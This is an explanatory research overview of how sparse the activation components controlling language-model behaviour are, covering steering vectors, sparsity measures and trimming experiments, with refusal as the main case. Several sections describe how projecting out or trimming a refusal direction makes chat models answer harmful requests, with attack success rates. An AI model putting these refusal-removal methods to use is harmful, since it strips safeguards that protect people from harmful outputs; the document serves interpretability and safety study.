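# How sparse are the activation components that control a language model's behaviour?

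## What does it mean for a few components to control a behaviour?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training fixes the weights, of which a large model has billions. The activations are intermediate results that the network computes afresh for each passage. Researchers have tried to trace particular behaviours, such as a cheerful tone or a refusal to help with a crime, to particular weights or activations. Several lines of work report that a small share of these numbers has most of the effect, which researchers call sparse control. Whether control counts as sparse depends a good deal on which numbers researchers count and how they change them.

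### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the design in terms that much later work adopted. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two sublayers: an attention block and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP). Neither block replaces the vector. Each reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in:

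x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x′ = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The running total is called the residual stream. Its entries are called coordinates (papers also say dimensions or channels). Small models have hundreds of them, and large models have up to tens of thousands.

The attention block moves information between tokens. It has several heads that work in parallel, and each head weights the earlier tokens and copies a transformed part of their vectors into the current token's vector. The feed-forward block works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a weight matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to *d* entries. The numbers that the second matrix multiplies are the neurons, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024)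 uses "neuron" only for these. The block's output is a sum over neurons, n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …, where n₁ is the activation of the first neuron and w₁ is a fixed vector of *d* weights. A neuron is therefore different from a coordinate of the residual stream, since one active neuron can change every coordinate.

What a percentage of a model means depends on which components are counted. Suppose a model has 32 layers, 4,000 coordinates and four times as many neurons in each feed-forward block, the typical ratio according to Elhage and colleagues. It has 64 sublayers, 512,000 neurons and, in the feed-forward matrices alone, about 4 billion weights. One per cent of that model could mean 40 coordinates, about 5,000 neurons or some 40 million weights. It could not refer to sublayers, because one sublayer out of 64 is already more than one per cent.

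### Steering by addition and by projection

One way to test whether some activations control a behaviour is to change them while the model runs. Subramani, Suresh and Peters did this with GPT-2, a small early model, in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022). They added a vector to the model's hidden states without changing its weights. To change the sentiment of a sentence, they averaged the vectors for negative sentences, subtracted the average for positive ones, and added the difference at various strengths. The sentence "the taste is excellent!" stayed the same at strengths 0.5 and 1. At 1.5 the output degenerated into repetitions of "bitter", and at 2 it became "the taste is unpleasant."

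Most later studies average the model's own activations instead. They run the model on one set of prompts and on a contrasting set, record the residual stream at the same place each time, and subtract:

r = (mean activation on set A) − (mean activation on set B)

This is the difference in means, the commonest kind of steering vector. There are two standard ways to use it. Addition shifts the activation by a chosen multiple α of the vector, positive to push towards A and negative to push away:

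x ← x + αr

Projection removes whatever part of the activation lies along r. With r̂ for the vector rescaled to length 1,

x ← x − (x · r̂) r̂

where the dot product x · r̂ multiplies matching entries and sums them, which measures how far x extends in the direction of r̂.

We can work through an example by hand using a model with four coordinates. Suppose two positive reviews give the activations (7, 0, 3, 1) and (5, 2, 3, 3), with mean (6, 1, 3, 2), and two negative reviews give (2, −2, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 2, 1), with mean (2, −1, 1, 1). The difference in means is r = (4, 2, 2, 1). Its length is √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5, so the unit vector is r̂ = (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

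For a new activation x = (9, 4, 2, 2), addition with α = 1 gives (13, 6, 4, 3). Projection first computes x · r̂ = 7.2 + 1.6 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 10, then subtracts 10r̂ = (8, 4, 4, 2), which leaves (1, 0, −2, 0). The dot product of this result with r̂ is zero, so it has no component along r.

Subtracting r once (α = −1) instead gives (5, 2, 0, 1), which still extends 5 units along r̂, half the original amount. If the activation had been (1, 0, −2, 0), projection would have changed nothing, while subtraction would have moved it from 0 to −5 along r̂. Addition applies the same shift to every activation, whereas projection removes only the component that the activation already has along r̂.

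### Refusal, the usual test case

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and most studies of sparse control now examine this behaviour. Refusal is easy to elicit and fairly easy to recognise, and it matters for safety.

Much of this work starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model it found a single vector that controlled refusal in both senses. The vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Projecting this direction out largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The models don't need this direction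 to work in general, since removing it barely changed their scores on most tests of general ability. However, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell consistently.

Arditi and colleagues called the result an existence proof and said that they did not know what the direction means. It might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found that one direction was enough in smaller models but not in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, whichever of several methods was used to find it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including safety refusals and refusals of requests that were beyond the model's abilities or too vague to answer. These directions typically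 had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean identical, 0 unrelated), but adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way. After the safety direction was removed, roughly a third to a half of requests outside the safety categories were still refused. "A single direction" therefore describes how easily refusal can be raised or lowered better than it describes how the model represents refusal.

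The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer, usually as judged by a second model. Studies define success differently, and some count any answer that isn't a refusal, even if it contains nothing harmful. Winninger, who used one strict and one lenient judge, considers measurement the main weakness of his study and notes that changing a judge's instructions can change its score. Success rates are therefore safer to compare within a study than between studies.

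### Three things "sparse" can mean

The 2024 result is about directions rather than components, and the two are easy to confuse. The vector (4, 2, 2, 1) is a single direction, but all four of its entries are nonzero. In a model with 4,000 coordinates, a single refusal direction could have 4,000 entries of similar size, and every experiment in the last few paragraphs could still have had the same result.

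A behaviour can be sparse in three senses. First, it may depend on only a few directions. Second, most of a direction's length may sit in a few coordinates. The vectors (5, 0, 0, 0) and (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) each define one direction and have the same length, but only the first is sparse in this sense. Rotating the axes can turn one into the other, so counting coordinates is informative only if the model treats its axes specially, that is, has a privileged basis. Third, only a few parts of the network (heads, neurons, sublayers or weights) may write the direction into the residual stream or respond to it.

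Neither of the last two kinds of sparsity implies the other, because a single neuron can write a vector that changes every coordinate, and every sublayer can contribute a little to the same coordinate. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, measured the two separately in four models. Steering 28 to 48 per cent of the sublayers before the point of intervention reproduced most or all of the effect of steering the whole residual stream at that point, and steering about half the coordinates within those sublayers was enough. The coordinates that dominated the refusal direction were generally not the ones single sublayers wrote to most strongly, and the concentration appeared only when the sublayers' outputs were added together.

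### Predictive, necessary, sufficient

Studies also differ in what they show about the components they single out. The weakest claim is that a component is predictive, meaning that someone who reads its activation can tell what the input is about or what the model will do. Researchers test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations.

Probes can succeed for reasons that have little to do with how the model works. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of the language model BERT far better than chance. But at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the same layer in copies of BERT with random weights. Even in a trained model, a probe can use different features from those the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the activations of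 a Gemma model into features and compared those that a truthfulness probe relied on with those that affected the output. Removing features that both the probe and the model used flipped the answer in up to 27 per cent of cases. Removing the same number of features that only the probe used flipped it in 6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for random features.

The same gap between prediction and control appears for whole directions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that the direction that best predicts a concept is not the one that best steers it at a fixed level of side effects. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), restricting probes to directions with a large effect on later layers lowered median accuracy only slightly, from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent, and improved steering by a median of 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model. The components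 that best predict a behaviour are therefore only candidates for controlling it, and an intervention is needed to show which ones do.

The standard intervention is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one component's activation with the saved one, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the test detects components that deal with the landmark but not those that handle English grammar. Ablation is a cruder method that replaces the component's activation with zero or its average, which can put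 the model into a state that no real input would produce.

Patching runs in two directions, and they answer different questions. Let Y be a score for the behaviour, *a* a prompt that produces it and *b* a similar prompt that does not. For a component M, following Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*,

necessity of M = Y(*a*) − Y(*a*, with M as it was on *b*)

sufficiency of M = Y(*b*, with M as it was on *a*) − Y(*b*)

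A component is necessary if corrupting it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if restoring it alone brings the behaviour back. Neither property implies the other, as we can see in a model with only two relevant heads, A and B. Let Y be 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, and let both heads be off on prompt *b*.

| Test | Behaviour requires A **and** B | Behaviour requires A **or** B |
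| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessity of A | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Sufficiency of A | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Necessity of A and B together | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 if one survives, 1 − 0 = 1 with both gone |

In the right-hand column, head B is a backup. Someone who ablated the heads one at a time would find no effect from either and might conclude that neither matters, although together they produce the whole behaviour.

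Real models contain such backups. GPT-2 completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", using certain attention heads to copy the name. When researchers ablate those heads, others that had been mostly inactive take over. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that when they tested each group by itself, the backups had a higher necessity score (0.74) than the primary heads (0.14). When they prevented compensation by holding later components at their original values, the primary heads scored higher (1.16) than the backups (0.60). *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar compensation between whole attention layers. Compensation usually restores only part of the lost effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70 per cent, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) likewise found that ablating a head with backups still causes a small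 but noticeable change. Ablating components one at a time therefore tends to understate their importance but not hide it completely.

Redundancy also means that a small sufficient set may not be the only one. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain neuron groups in models from three families. It found that alternative sufficient groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

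The word "sufficient" can also mislead in studies of refusal, because the effect a study reproduces is often the *loss* of refusal. The sublayers that Siu and colleagues identified are sufficient in this sense, because steering them alone suppresses refusal about as well as steering everything. This shows that refusal depends on what those sublayers contribute together. It does not show that they could produce a refusal without the rest of the network, or that each of them is indispensable.

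Training can change how redundant the components are. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training a model to refuse through several directions, each meant to be enough to trigger refusal on its own, so that no single direction is necessary.

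## How is sparsity measured, and what does a dense vector look like?

We need a measure of concentration to show that a few components carry most of a vector, and we need to compare the vector's score with that of a vector that isn't concentrated. The comparison matters more than the choice of measure, because even an ordinary dense vector has components of quite uneven size.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is the norm share, the fraction of a vector's squared length that a chosen set S of entries holds:

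norm share of S = (sum of vᵢ² over S) / (sum of vᵢ² over all entries)

The vector (4, 2, 2, 1) from the previous section has squared entries of 16, 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 25. The largest entry accounts for 64 per cent of the squared length, the largest two for 80 per cent and the largest three for 96 per cent.

The participation ratio converts the whole vector into an effective number of entries:

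PR(v) = (Σ vᵢ²)² / Σ vᵢ⁴

The participation ratio equals 1 if only one entry is nonzero and *d* if all *d* entries have the same size. For the example vector it is 625/289, or about 2.2, so the vector is about as spread out as one with two equal entries. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) compared fifteen measures, including the reciprocal of this one. Shifting a little size from a larger entry to a smaller one should make a vector less sparse, but they found that this measure can indicate the opposite. For example, changing (0.3, 1, 2) to (0.31, 0.99, 2) lowers the participation ratio slightly, from 1.523 to 1.518.

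Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, use a measure based on entropy, which they call the concentration degree. With pᵢ for the norm share of entry i,

R(v) = log d + Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

R is 0 when all entries have the same size and log d when only one is nonzero. In the example, the shares are 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so R = 1.386 − 1.001 = 0.39, out of a maximum of 1.39.

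The fourth measure is the number of components needed to keep a given share of a quantity, such as the vector's squared length or its effect on behaviour. Keeping 95 per cent of the example vector's squared length takes three entries. For behaviour, suppose that adding the whole vector turns 80 of 100 neutral reviews positive, while adding only its one, two or three largest entries turns 40, 68 or 76 of them positive. Keeping 90 per cent of the effect (72 reviews) then takes three entries.

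The behavioural count is more relevant to control but harder to find. The squares of a vector's entries add up to its squared length, so ranking the entries by size gives the smallest set that holds a given share of that total. Behavioural effects don't add up this way, and *n* components have 2ⁿ subsets, too many to test. Siu and colleagues therefore removed sublayers one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal mattered least. This kind of search finds a sufficient set, but a smaller one may exist.

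### The Gaussian baseline

A random direction provides a baseline for measuring sparsity because it has no special relation to its coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) points out that we can draw one by sampling each entry independently from a normal (Gaussian) distribution and then rescaling the vector. The superposition hypothesis also gives a reason to expect directions in a language model to be dense. According to this hypothesis, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) takes as its starting point, a network represents more features than it has coordinates by letting their directions overlap, so the features cannot each have their own axis.

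Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011), in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*, give a general formula for the squared length that lies outside the largest entries of a long random vector. The normal case is short enough to derive here. Let φ be the standard normal density and Q(t) the probability of a value above t. The fraction of entries larger than t in size, counting both signs, is

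p = 2Q(t)

The total variance is 1, so these entries hold a share of the squared length equal to 2∫x²φ(x)dx, taken from t to infinity. The derivative of φ(x) is −xφ(x), so integrating by parts turns the integral into tφ(t) + Q(t). Therefore

norm share of the largest fraction p = 2[tφ(t) + Q(t)]

For the top 10 per cent, t is 1.645, φ(t) is 0.103 and Q(t) is 0.05, which gives 2(0.170 + 0.050) = 0.44. The largest tenth of the entries therefore hold 44 per cent of the squared length, even though every entry comes from the same Gaussian distribution. The table also includes the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. Gribonval and colleagues derive its share as p[1 + ln(1/p) + ½(ln(1/p))²].

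| Largest entries kept | Norm share, Gaussian | Norm share, Laplace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8% | 16% |
| 10% | 44% | 60% |
| 50% | 93% | 97% |
| Needed for a 95% share | 55% of entries | 44% of entries |

Even a vector whose entries are drawn from a Laplace distribution is not sparse in the strict sense. Gribonval and colleagues show that no small fraction of the entries holds nearly all of the vector's squared length, and that the same is true for any distribution with a finite fourth moment (the average fourth power of an entry). A histogram with visible tails is therefore weak evidence of sparsity.

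The other measures also have Gaussian baselines. The participation ratio of a long Gaussian vector is about d/3, where d is its length, because the average fourth power of a standard normal variable is 3. R(v) is about 0.73 regardless of length.

Measured by norm share, the refusal directions that Siu and colleagues studied are barely more concentrated than random ones. They found that 95 per cent of the squared length lay in 51 to 54 per cent of the coordinates, and took this as a sign of sparsity, but a Gaussian vector needs 55 per cent to reach the same share. They also describe the entries as roughly Gaussian with heavy tails, with between one and eight extreme entries per model.

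The baseline also has to suit the way the vector was made. Mao and colleagues computed R for vectors of 8,192 coefficients that describe how one feed-forward block of a small Llama model responds to a very large value in one input coordinate. One coordinate scored 9.009, out of a maximum possible 9.011, and the average was 2.908. The baseline of 0.73 is too low for these vectors, because each coefficient is a product that includes two weights, and the formula sets it to zero whenever one of those weights is negative. If the weights were independent Gaussian draws and the remaining factor were constant, R would be about 2.15. The average coordinate is therefore only moderately concentrated, but the top one is far more concentrated than chance would produce.

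### Why a dense vector survives trimming

Suppose we keep the entries in S, set the rest to zero and call the result u. The dot product of u with the original v is the sum of vᵢ² over S, which is s‖v‖² if S has norm share s. The length of u is √s‖v‖. The cosine similarity between the two is then

cos(u, v) = s‖v‖² / (√s‖v‖ · ‖v‖) = √s

The cosine is the square root of the norm share, so it stays higher as entries are removed. Keeping the two largest entries of (4, 2, 2, 1) gives (4, 2, 0, 0), with a norm share of 0.8 and a cosine of 0.89. For a long Gaussian vector, keeping the largest half of the entries gives a cosine of 0.96, the largest tenth gives 0.66, and the largest 1 per cent gives 0.29. In a model with 4,000 coordinates, 1 per cent is 40 entries, and a cosine of 0.29 is well above the 1/√4,000, or about 0.016, typically found between two unrelated directions.

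If we choose the entries at random instead, keeping a fraction q of them keeps about a fraction q of the squared length, so the cosine with the original vector is about √q. Keeping half the entries gives 0.71, and keeping a tenth gives 0.32. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that refusal steering mostly survives when up to about 40 per cent of coordinates are removed at random. We'd expect this from a dense vector, because it would still have a cosine of 0.77 with the original.

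Trimming also weakens the push in the original direction. The trimmed vector u extends only s times as far in that direction as v, so keeping a random half of the entries halves the push. Doubling the steering strength restores it, but also doubles the part of u that points in other directions. For a fair comparison of trimmed and full vectors, experimenters have to report whether they rescaled them.

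We can tell sparse and dense vectors apart by repeating random trimming and measuring how much the results vary. If each entry is kept independently with probability q, the share of the squared norm that is kept has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/PR), where PR is the participation ratio. For a Gaussian vector with 4,000 entries and q = 0.5, this is about 1.4 percentage points, so nearly all random halves keep a similar share. For a vector with one nonzero entry, it is 50 points, because each trial is equally likely to keep everything or nothing.

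These measures are all geometric. A cosine of 0.96 makes it likely that the trimmed vector will steer the model in much the same way as the full one, but later layers are non-linear and could respond mainly to a few of the coordinates. To show that they do, an experiment must find that the small set of kept coordinates has more effect than its share of the norm predicts, or that the discarded coordinates have less effect than their share predicts.

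### Sparsity depends on the axes

Rotating the axes can make a sparse vector dense, which changes its sparsity scores. Suppose a vector has 100 entries, of which one is 10 and the rest are zero, and a rotation turns them into 100 entries of size 1. The norm share of its largest entry falls from 100 per cent to 1 per cent, its participation ratio rises from 1 to 100, and R falls from 4.6 to 0. The angles between this vector and any others rotated with it stay the same. A random rotation would have nearly the same effect, leaving entries that look like Gaussian draws, so a vector that is perfectly sparse in one set of axes can match the Gaussian baseline in another.

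A test of whether coordinates matter has to rotate the vector and the activations together. Siu and colleagues rotated only the refusal direction. They kept as many of its largest coordinates as before, applied it to unrotated activations and found that steering fell to between 0.6 and 11 per cent of its normal effect. They concluded that the model's own axes are special. But a randomly rotated direction is almost perpendicular to the original, so it would probably have failed even with all its coordinates. If they had rotated the activations too, the largest half of the coordinates would have given a cosine of about 0.96 with the full direction, and steering might have worked nearly as well as it did before the rotation.

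Pham and colleagues steered models in different coordinates. They used a random matrix and a non-linear function to map activations into a larger space, added a difference in means there, and mapped the result back. This generally steered models slightly better than adding the vector in the usual space, so steering by addition doesn't seem to need the original axes.

### Where privileged axes come from

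Neurons are special axes because the feed-forward block applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately. For example, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns (3, −3) into (3, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same vector becomes (4.24, 0), which the function does not change, and rotating back gives (3, −3). The result depends on the axes, so it makes sense to count neurons.

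In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual stream coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that sometimes took extreme values. Elhage and colleagues had expected each feature to spread over all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its size in each. They expected this because every sublayer reads from and writes to the residual stream through a full matrix, so we could rotate the stream and adjust all the matrices to match without changing the function the model computes.

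Kurtosis is one measure of sparsity. It is the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of the average squared deviation. For a vector of *d* entries with mean zero, kurtosis equals *d* divided by the participation ratio, so it is about 3 for a Gaussian vector and about *d* for one with a single nonzero entry. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

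The researchers then tested possible causes of the extreme values. Normalisation layers, which rescale the stream before each sublayer reads it, usually multiply every coordinate by its own learned gain. Replacing these with one shared gain left the extreme values in place. Rotating the finished model barely affected its predictions, which ruled out rounding errors as the cause. Finally, the researchers trained a model in which each sublayer read and wrote through its own fixed random rotation. The extreme values almost disappeared, and the model performed as well as the original. A transformer can evidently work without special axes in its residual stream, but something in ordinary training creates them.

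They mainly suspected Adam, the usual method for updating a language model's weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the axes doesn't change its path. Adam rescales the step for each weight according to that weight's recent gradients. On its first step, a gradient of (10, 0.1) moves both weights by almost the same amount. If the axes were rotated, the same gradient would usually produce a step in a different direction.

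Caples and Neuhaus (*Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, 2024) trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with SGD. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of its activations passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, but SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to predict text equally well. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (*From Attention to Activation*, 2024) avoided the slow training with a variant of Adam that randomly rotates the gradients before rescaling them, then rotates the step back. In a 130-million-parameter model, kurtosis fell from 140 to 3.0, and the model predicted text almost as well.

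Adam isn't the only cause. Kaul and colleagues' model also had a single shared gain and a modified attention formula. When they restored separate gains for each coordinate, kurtosis rose to 381 despite the new optimiser. Restoring the standard attention formula instead raised it to 323. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found something similar at 1.4 billion parameters in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam. They then switched to Muon, an optimiser that doesn't rescale each weight separately, for everything except the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output), and it was still 1,575. It fell to 0.04 only when they also used a single shared gain and added a learned matrix that spreads the embeddings' values over the coordinates. Average benchmark scores hardly differed (41.5 with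 Adam and 41.4 without the extreme values).

*S2D* (2026) concludes from earlier evidence of this kind that the extreme magnitudes are by-products of training and that models don't need them to function. This is well supported for models trained to do without them, but it doesn't follow that a model which already has them would still work if they were removed.

A privileged basis also doesn't guarantee a sparse steering vector. Kaul and colleagues report that the same coordinates take extreme values whatever the input. If a coordinate averages 500 on both harmful and harmless prompts, the difference in means at that coordinate is zero. An extreme coordinate contributes to the steering vector only as much as its mean differs between the two sets of prompts, so researchers have to measure the concentration of the steering vector itself.

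### What the percentage is a percentage of

A single experiment can produce several correct sparsity figures, the largest more than six times the smallest, depending on what is counted. In Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers, Siu and colleagues intervened just before the layer numbered 19 and counted 39 earlier components: 19 attention blocks, 19 feed-forward blocks and the embedding. Their sufficient set had 11 sublayers, which is 28 per cent of those components and 15 per cent of all 72 sublayers in the model. Within those 11, they needed to steer only 53 per cent of the coordinates. If we count pairs of one component and one coordinate, the intervention covered 15 per cent of the pairs before that layer and about 8 per cent of the pairs in all the model's sublayers.

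Two of Hurley and Rickard's six criteria for sparsity measures help explain such differences. Adding zeros to a vector should make it count as sparser, and joining a vector to an exact copy of itself should leave its score unchanged. With four zeros added, (4, 2, 2, 1) still needs three entries for 95 per cent of its squared length, but their share of all entries falls from 75 to 38 per cent. The participation ratio stays at 2.2, while R rises from 0.39 to 1.08. Appending a copy instead doubles the participation ratio to 4.3 and leaves R unchanged. Of the fifteen measures, only the Gini index, which economists use to measure wealth inequality, met all six criteria.

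A study can therefore lower its percentage by counting more components that were never likely to matter, such as layers after the point of intervention. The absolute number doesn't have this problem, but it is hard to compare across different types of unit. In the 32-layer model of the previous section, removing one neuron disconnects 8,000 feed-forward weights, while removing one coordinate of the residual stream disconnects about a million, as many as removing 128 neurons, because every feed-forward block reads from and writes to that coordinate.

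## How much of a steering vector can be removed before it stops working?

We can test how much of a steering vector matters by setting some of its entries to zero and steering with the rest. Even a dense vector should still work after many of its entries are removed, so a result suggests sparsity when the trimmed vector works better than its remaining length predicts. In one experiment, a vector with only 9 of its 3,072 entries left still stopped a model from refusing most harmful requests, which the length of those entries can't explain. Other results that researchers have taken as evidence of sparsity, including steering with half the entries, are about what we'd expect from a dense vector.

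### Trimming refusal vectors in three models

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha trimmed refusal vectors in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. In all three, they used the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts. In Gemma and Llama, they also trained two vectors, one to make example responses more likely and one to make a preferred response more likely than its opposite. Adding a vector made the models refuse harmless prompts, and subtracting it made them answer harmful ones.

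The researchers chose which entries to keep in four ways. The first kept the largest entries, and the second kept entries at random. The third ranked coordinates by gradient, which is how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in that coordinate, ignoring the size of the vector's entry. The fourth multiplied the gradient by the entry to estimate the entry's indirect effect, which is how much it contributes to the change in behaviour.

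The table shows results for the difference in means, at a level of trimming where the gradient method still kept most of the effect. The first number in each cell is the percentage of harmful requests from the StrongReject benchmark that received a harmful answer, as judged by a safety classifier. The researchers did not use this benchmark when choosing coordinates. The second number is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused, which they counted by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Without steering, the models answered 1 to 4 per cent of the harmful requests and refused at most 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

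| Model and share of entries removed | Full vector | Kept by gradient | Kept by indirect effect | Kept by size | Kept at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, 84% | 85 / 100 | 83 / 100 | 83 / 100 | 74 / 98 | 8 / 13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 96% | 87 / 97 | 83 / 97 | 83 / 96 | 76 / 34 | 28 / 4 |
| Qwen3 8B, 88% | 89 / 99 | 86 / 100 | 86 / 99 | 86 / 93 | 56 / 5 |

Some of the trained vectors still worked with an even smaller share of their entries. In Llama, the vector trained on preferences kept nearly its full effect in both directions with 2.4 per cent of its entries (about 74) when the researchers chose them by indirect effect.

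### Which of these results would a dense vector give?

If two trimmed versions of the same vector have the same norm share, they also have the same length and the same angle to the original, whichever entries they keep. They should therefore steer about equally well if later layers don't treat any coordinates specially.

A random fraction of the entries holds about the same fraction of the squared length, while the largest entries hold the share given by the Gaussian formula. For example, the largest 16 per cent of a Gaussian vector's entries hold 58 per cent of its squared length, so they should work about as well as a random 58 per cent. In Gemma, Cheng and colleagues tested a random 47 per cent and a random 67 per cent, but not 58 per cent. They tested similar pairs in the other two models.

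| Model | Entries kept | Norm share if the vector is Gaussian | Harmful requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | random 47% | 47% | 60% |
| | largest 16% | 58% | 74% |
| | random 67% | 67% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | random 17% | 17% | 67% |
| | largest 4% | 23% | 76% |
| | random 48% | 48% | 86% |
| Qwen3 8B | random 12% | 12% | 56% |
| | largest 3% | 19% | 69% |
| | random 44% | 44% | 82% |

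In every model, the largest entries fall between the two random sets, as expected if the vector is dense. The same is true for the study's two other sets of prompts, so all nine comparisons agree. The norm shares in the table are estimates, because the paper doesn't give measured ones, but the agreement is hard to attribute to chance. A dense steering vector can evidently still work when only its largest few per cent of entries are kept.

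Qwen departs from this pattern when only the largest 0.1 per cent of entries, a handful of coordinates, are kept. It still answered 44 per cent of the harmful requests, compared with 4 per cent for a random set of the same size. In a Gaussian vector these entries would hold about 1.3 per cent of the squared length, so Qwen's refusal vector probably has a few outlying entries. Siu and colleagues counted eight in the refusal direction of the smaller Qwen3-4B, more than in their other three models.

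A steering vector trimmed by gradient steers better than one trimmed by size to the same number of entries, even though it is never longer. Keeping the largest entries preserves as much of the vector's length as possible. With 4 per cent of the entries left in Llama, the gradient version made the model refuse 97 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 34 per cent for the version with the largest entries. Density can't explain this difference, so later layers must respond more strongly to some coordinates than to others.

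### Nine coordinates

The extreme case is Llama's difference-in-means vector. When the researchers kept only the nine coordinates with the largest gradients, the model answered 83 per cent of the StrongReject requests, compared with 87 per cent with the full vector. When they kept the nine largest entries instead, it answered 11 per cent.

In a Gaussian vector with this many entries, the nine largest would hold 3 per cent of the squared length. In the random trials, a random 17 per cent of the vector led to harmful answers for 67 per cent of requests, and a random 48 per cent did so for 86 per cent. By that comparison, the nine gradient-chosen coordinates had the effect of between a sixth and a half of the whole vector, at least five times what we would expect from their share of the squared length.

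Something about the way this model responds is concentrated in a few coordinates. Choosing coordinates by their gradient selects the ones that matter most, but with a dense gradient that would not be enough to explain the result. If the gradient were also Gaussian, its nine largest entries would hold 3 per cent of its squared length, and those coordinates would on average produce about 3 per cent of the vector's total first-order effect.

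However, the result did not hold for inducing refusal. When the researchers added the same nine entries to make the model refuse harmless prompts, it refused 4.5 per cent of them, compared with 97 per cent for the full vector. Adding a random 4 per cent of the entries had a similar effect (3.5 per cent). The nine entries had roughly the effect expected from their length.

Llama's asymmetry isn't general. In Gemma, a vector reduced to the 2 per cent of its entries with the highest gradients still induced refusal on 60 per cent of harmless prompts, but led to harmful answers for only 32 per cent of harmful requests. The 74 coordinates of Llama's preference-trained vector worked well for both inducing and removing refusal, which makes them the better example of sparse control over it.

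The nine-coordinate result is harder to interpret because Cheng and colleagues don't mention whether they rescaled the remaining entries after setting the others to zero. If they had scaled the nine entries up to restore the vector's original length, each would have been about 18 times as large as a typical entry of the full vector, a much stronger intervention. Rescaling alone wouldn't explain the result, though, because the nine largest entries would have been rescaled too, and they didn't work.

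They also don't say which nine coordinates these are. Some coordinates of the residual stream take extreme values on almost any input, and changing one of these could disturb much of the model's processing. That might remove refusal without being specific to it, which would fit the failure to induce refusal with the same entries. Any such disturbance couldn't have been very destructive, since the model still wrote answers that the classifier judged harmful. Knowing the nine positions, and how the trimmed vector affects unrelated tasks, would help to show whether the vector acts on refusal specifically or disturbs the model more generally.

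### Why a small entry can have a large effect

The study also traced the steering vector's effect through the later layers. The researchers represented the model as a network in which each connection, or edge, links one component's output to another's input. They then steered the model while holding most edges at their unsteered values. In Gemma, about 900 of 8,790 edges (10 per cent) were enough to recover 85 per cent of the steering effect, measured by the shift in the model's preference from its usual next token to the steered one. In Llama, it took about 13,500 of 124,441 edges (11 per cent).

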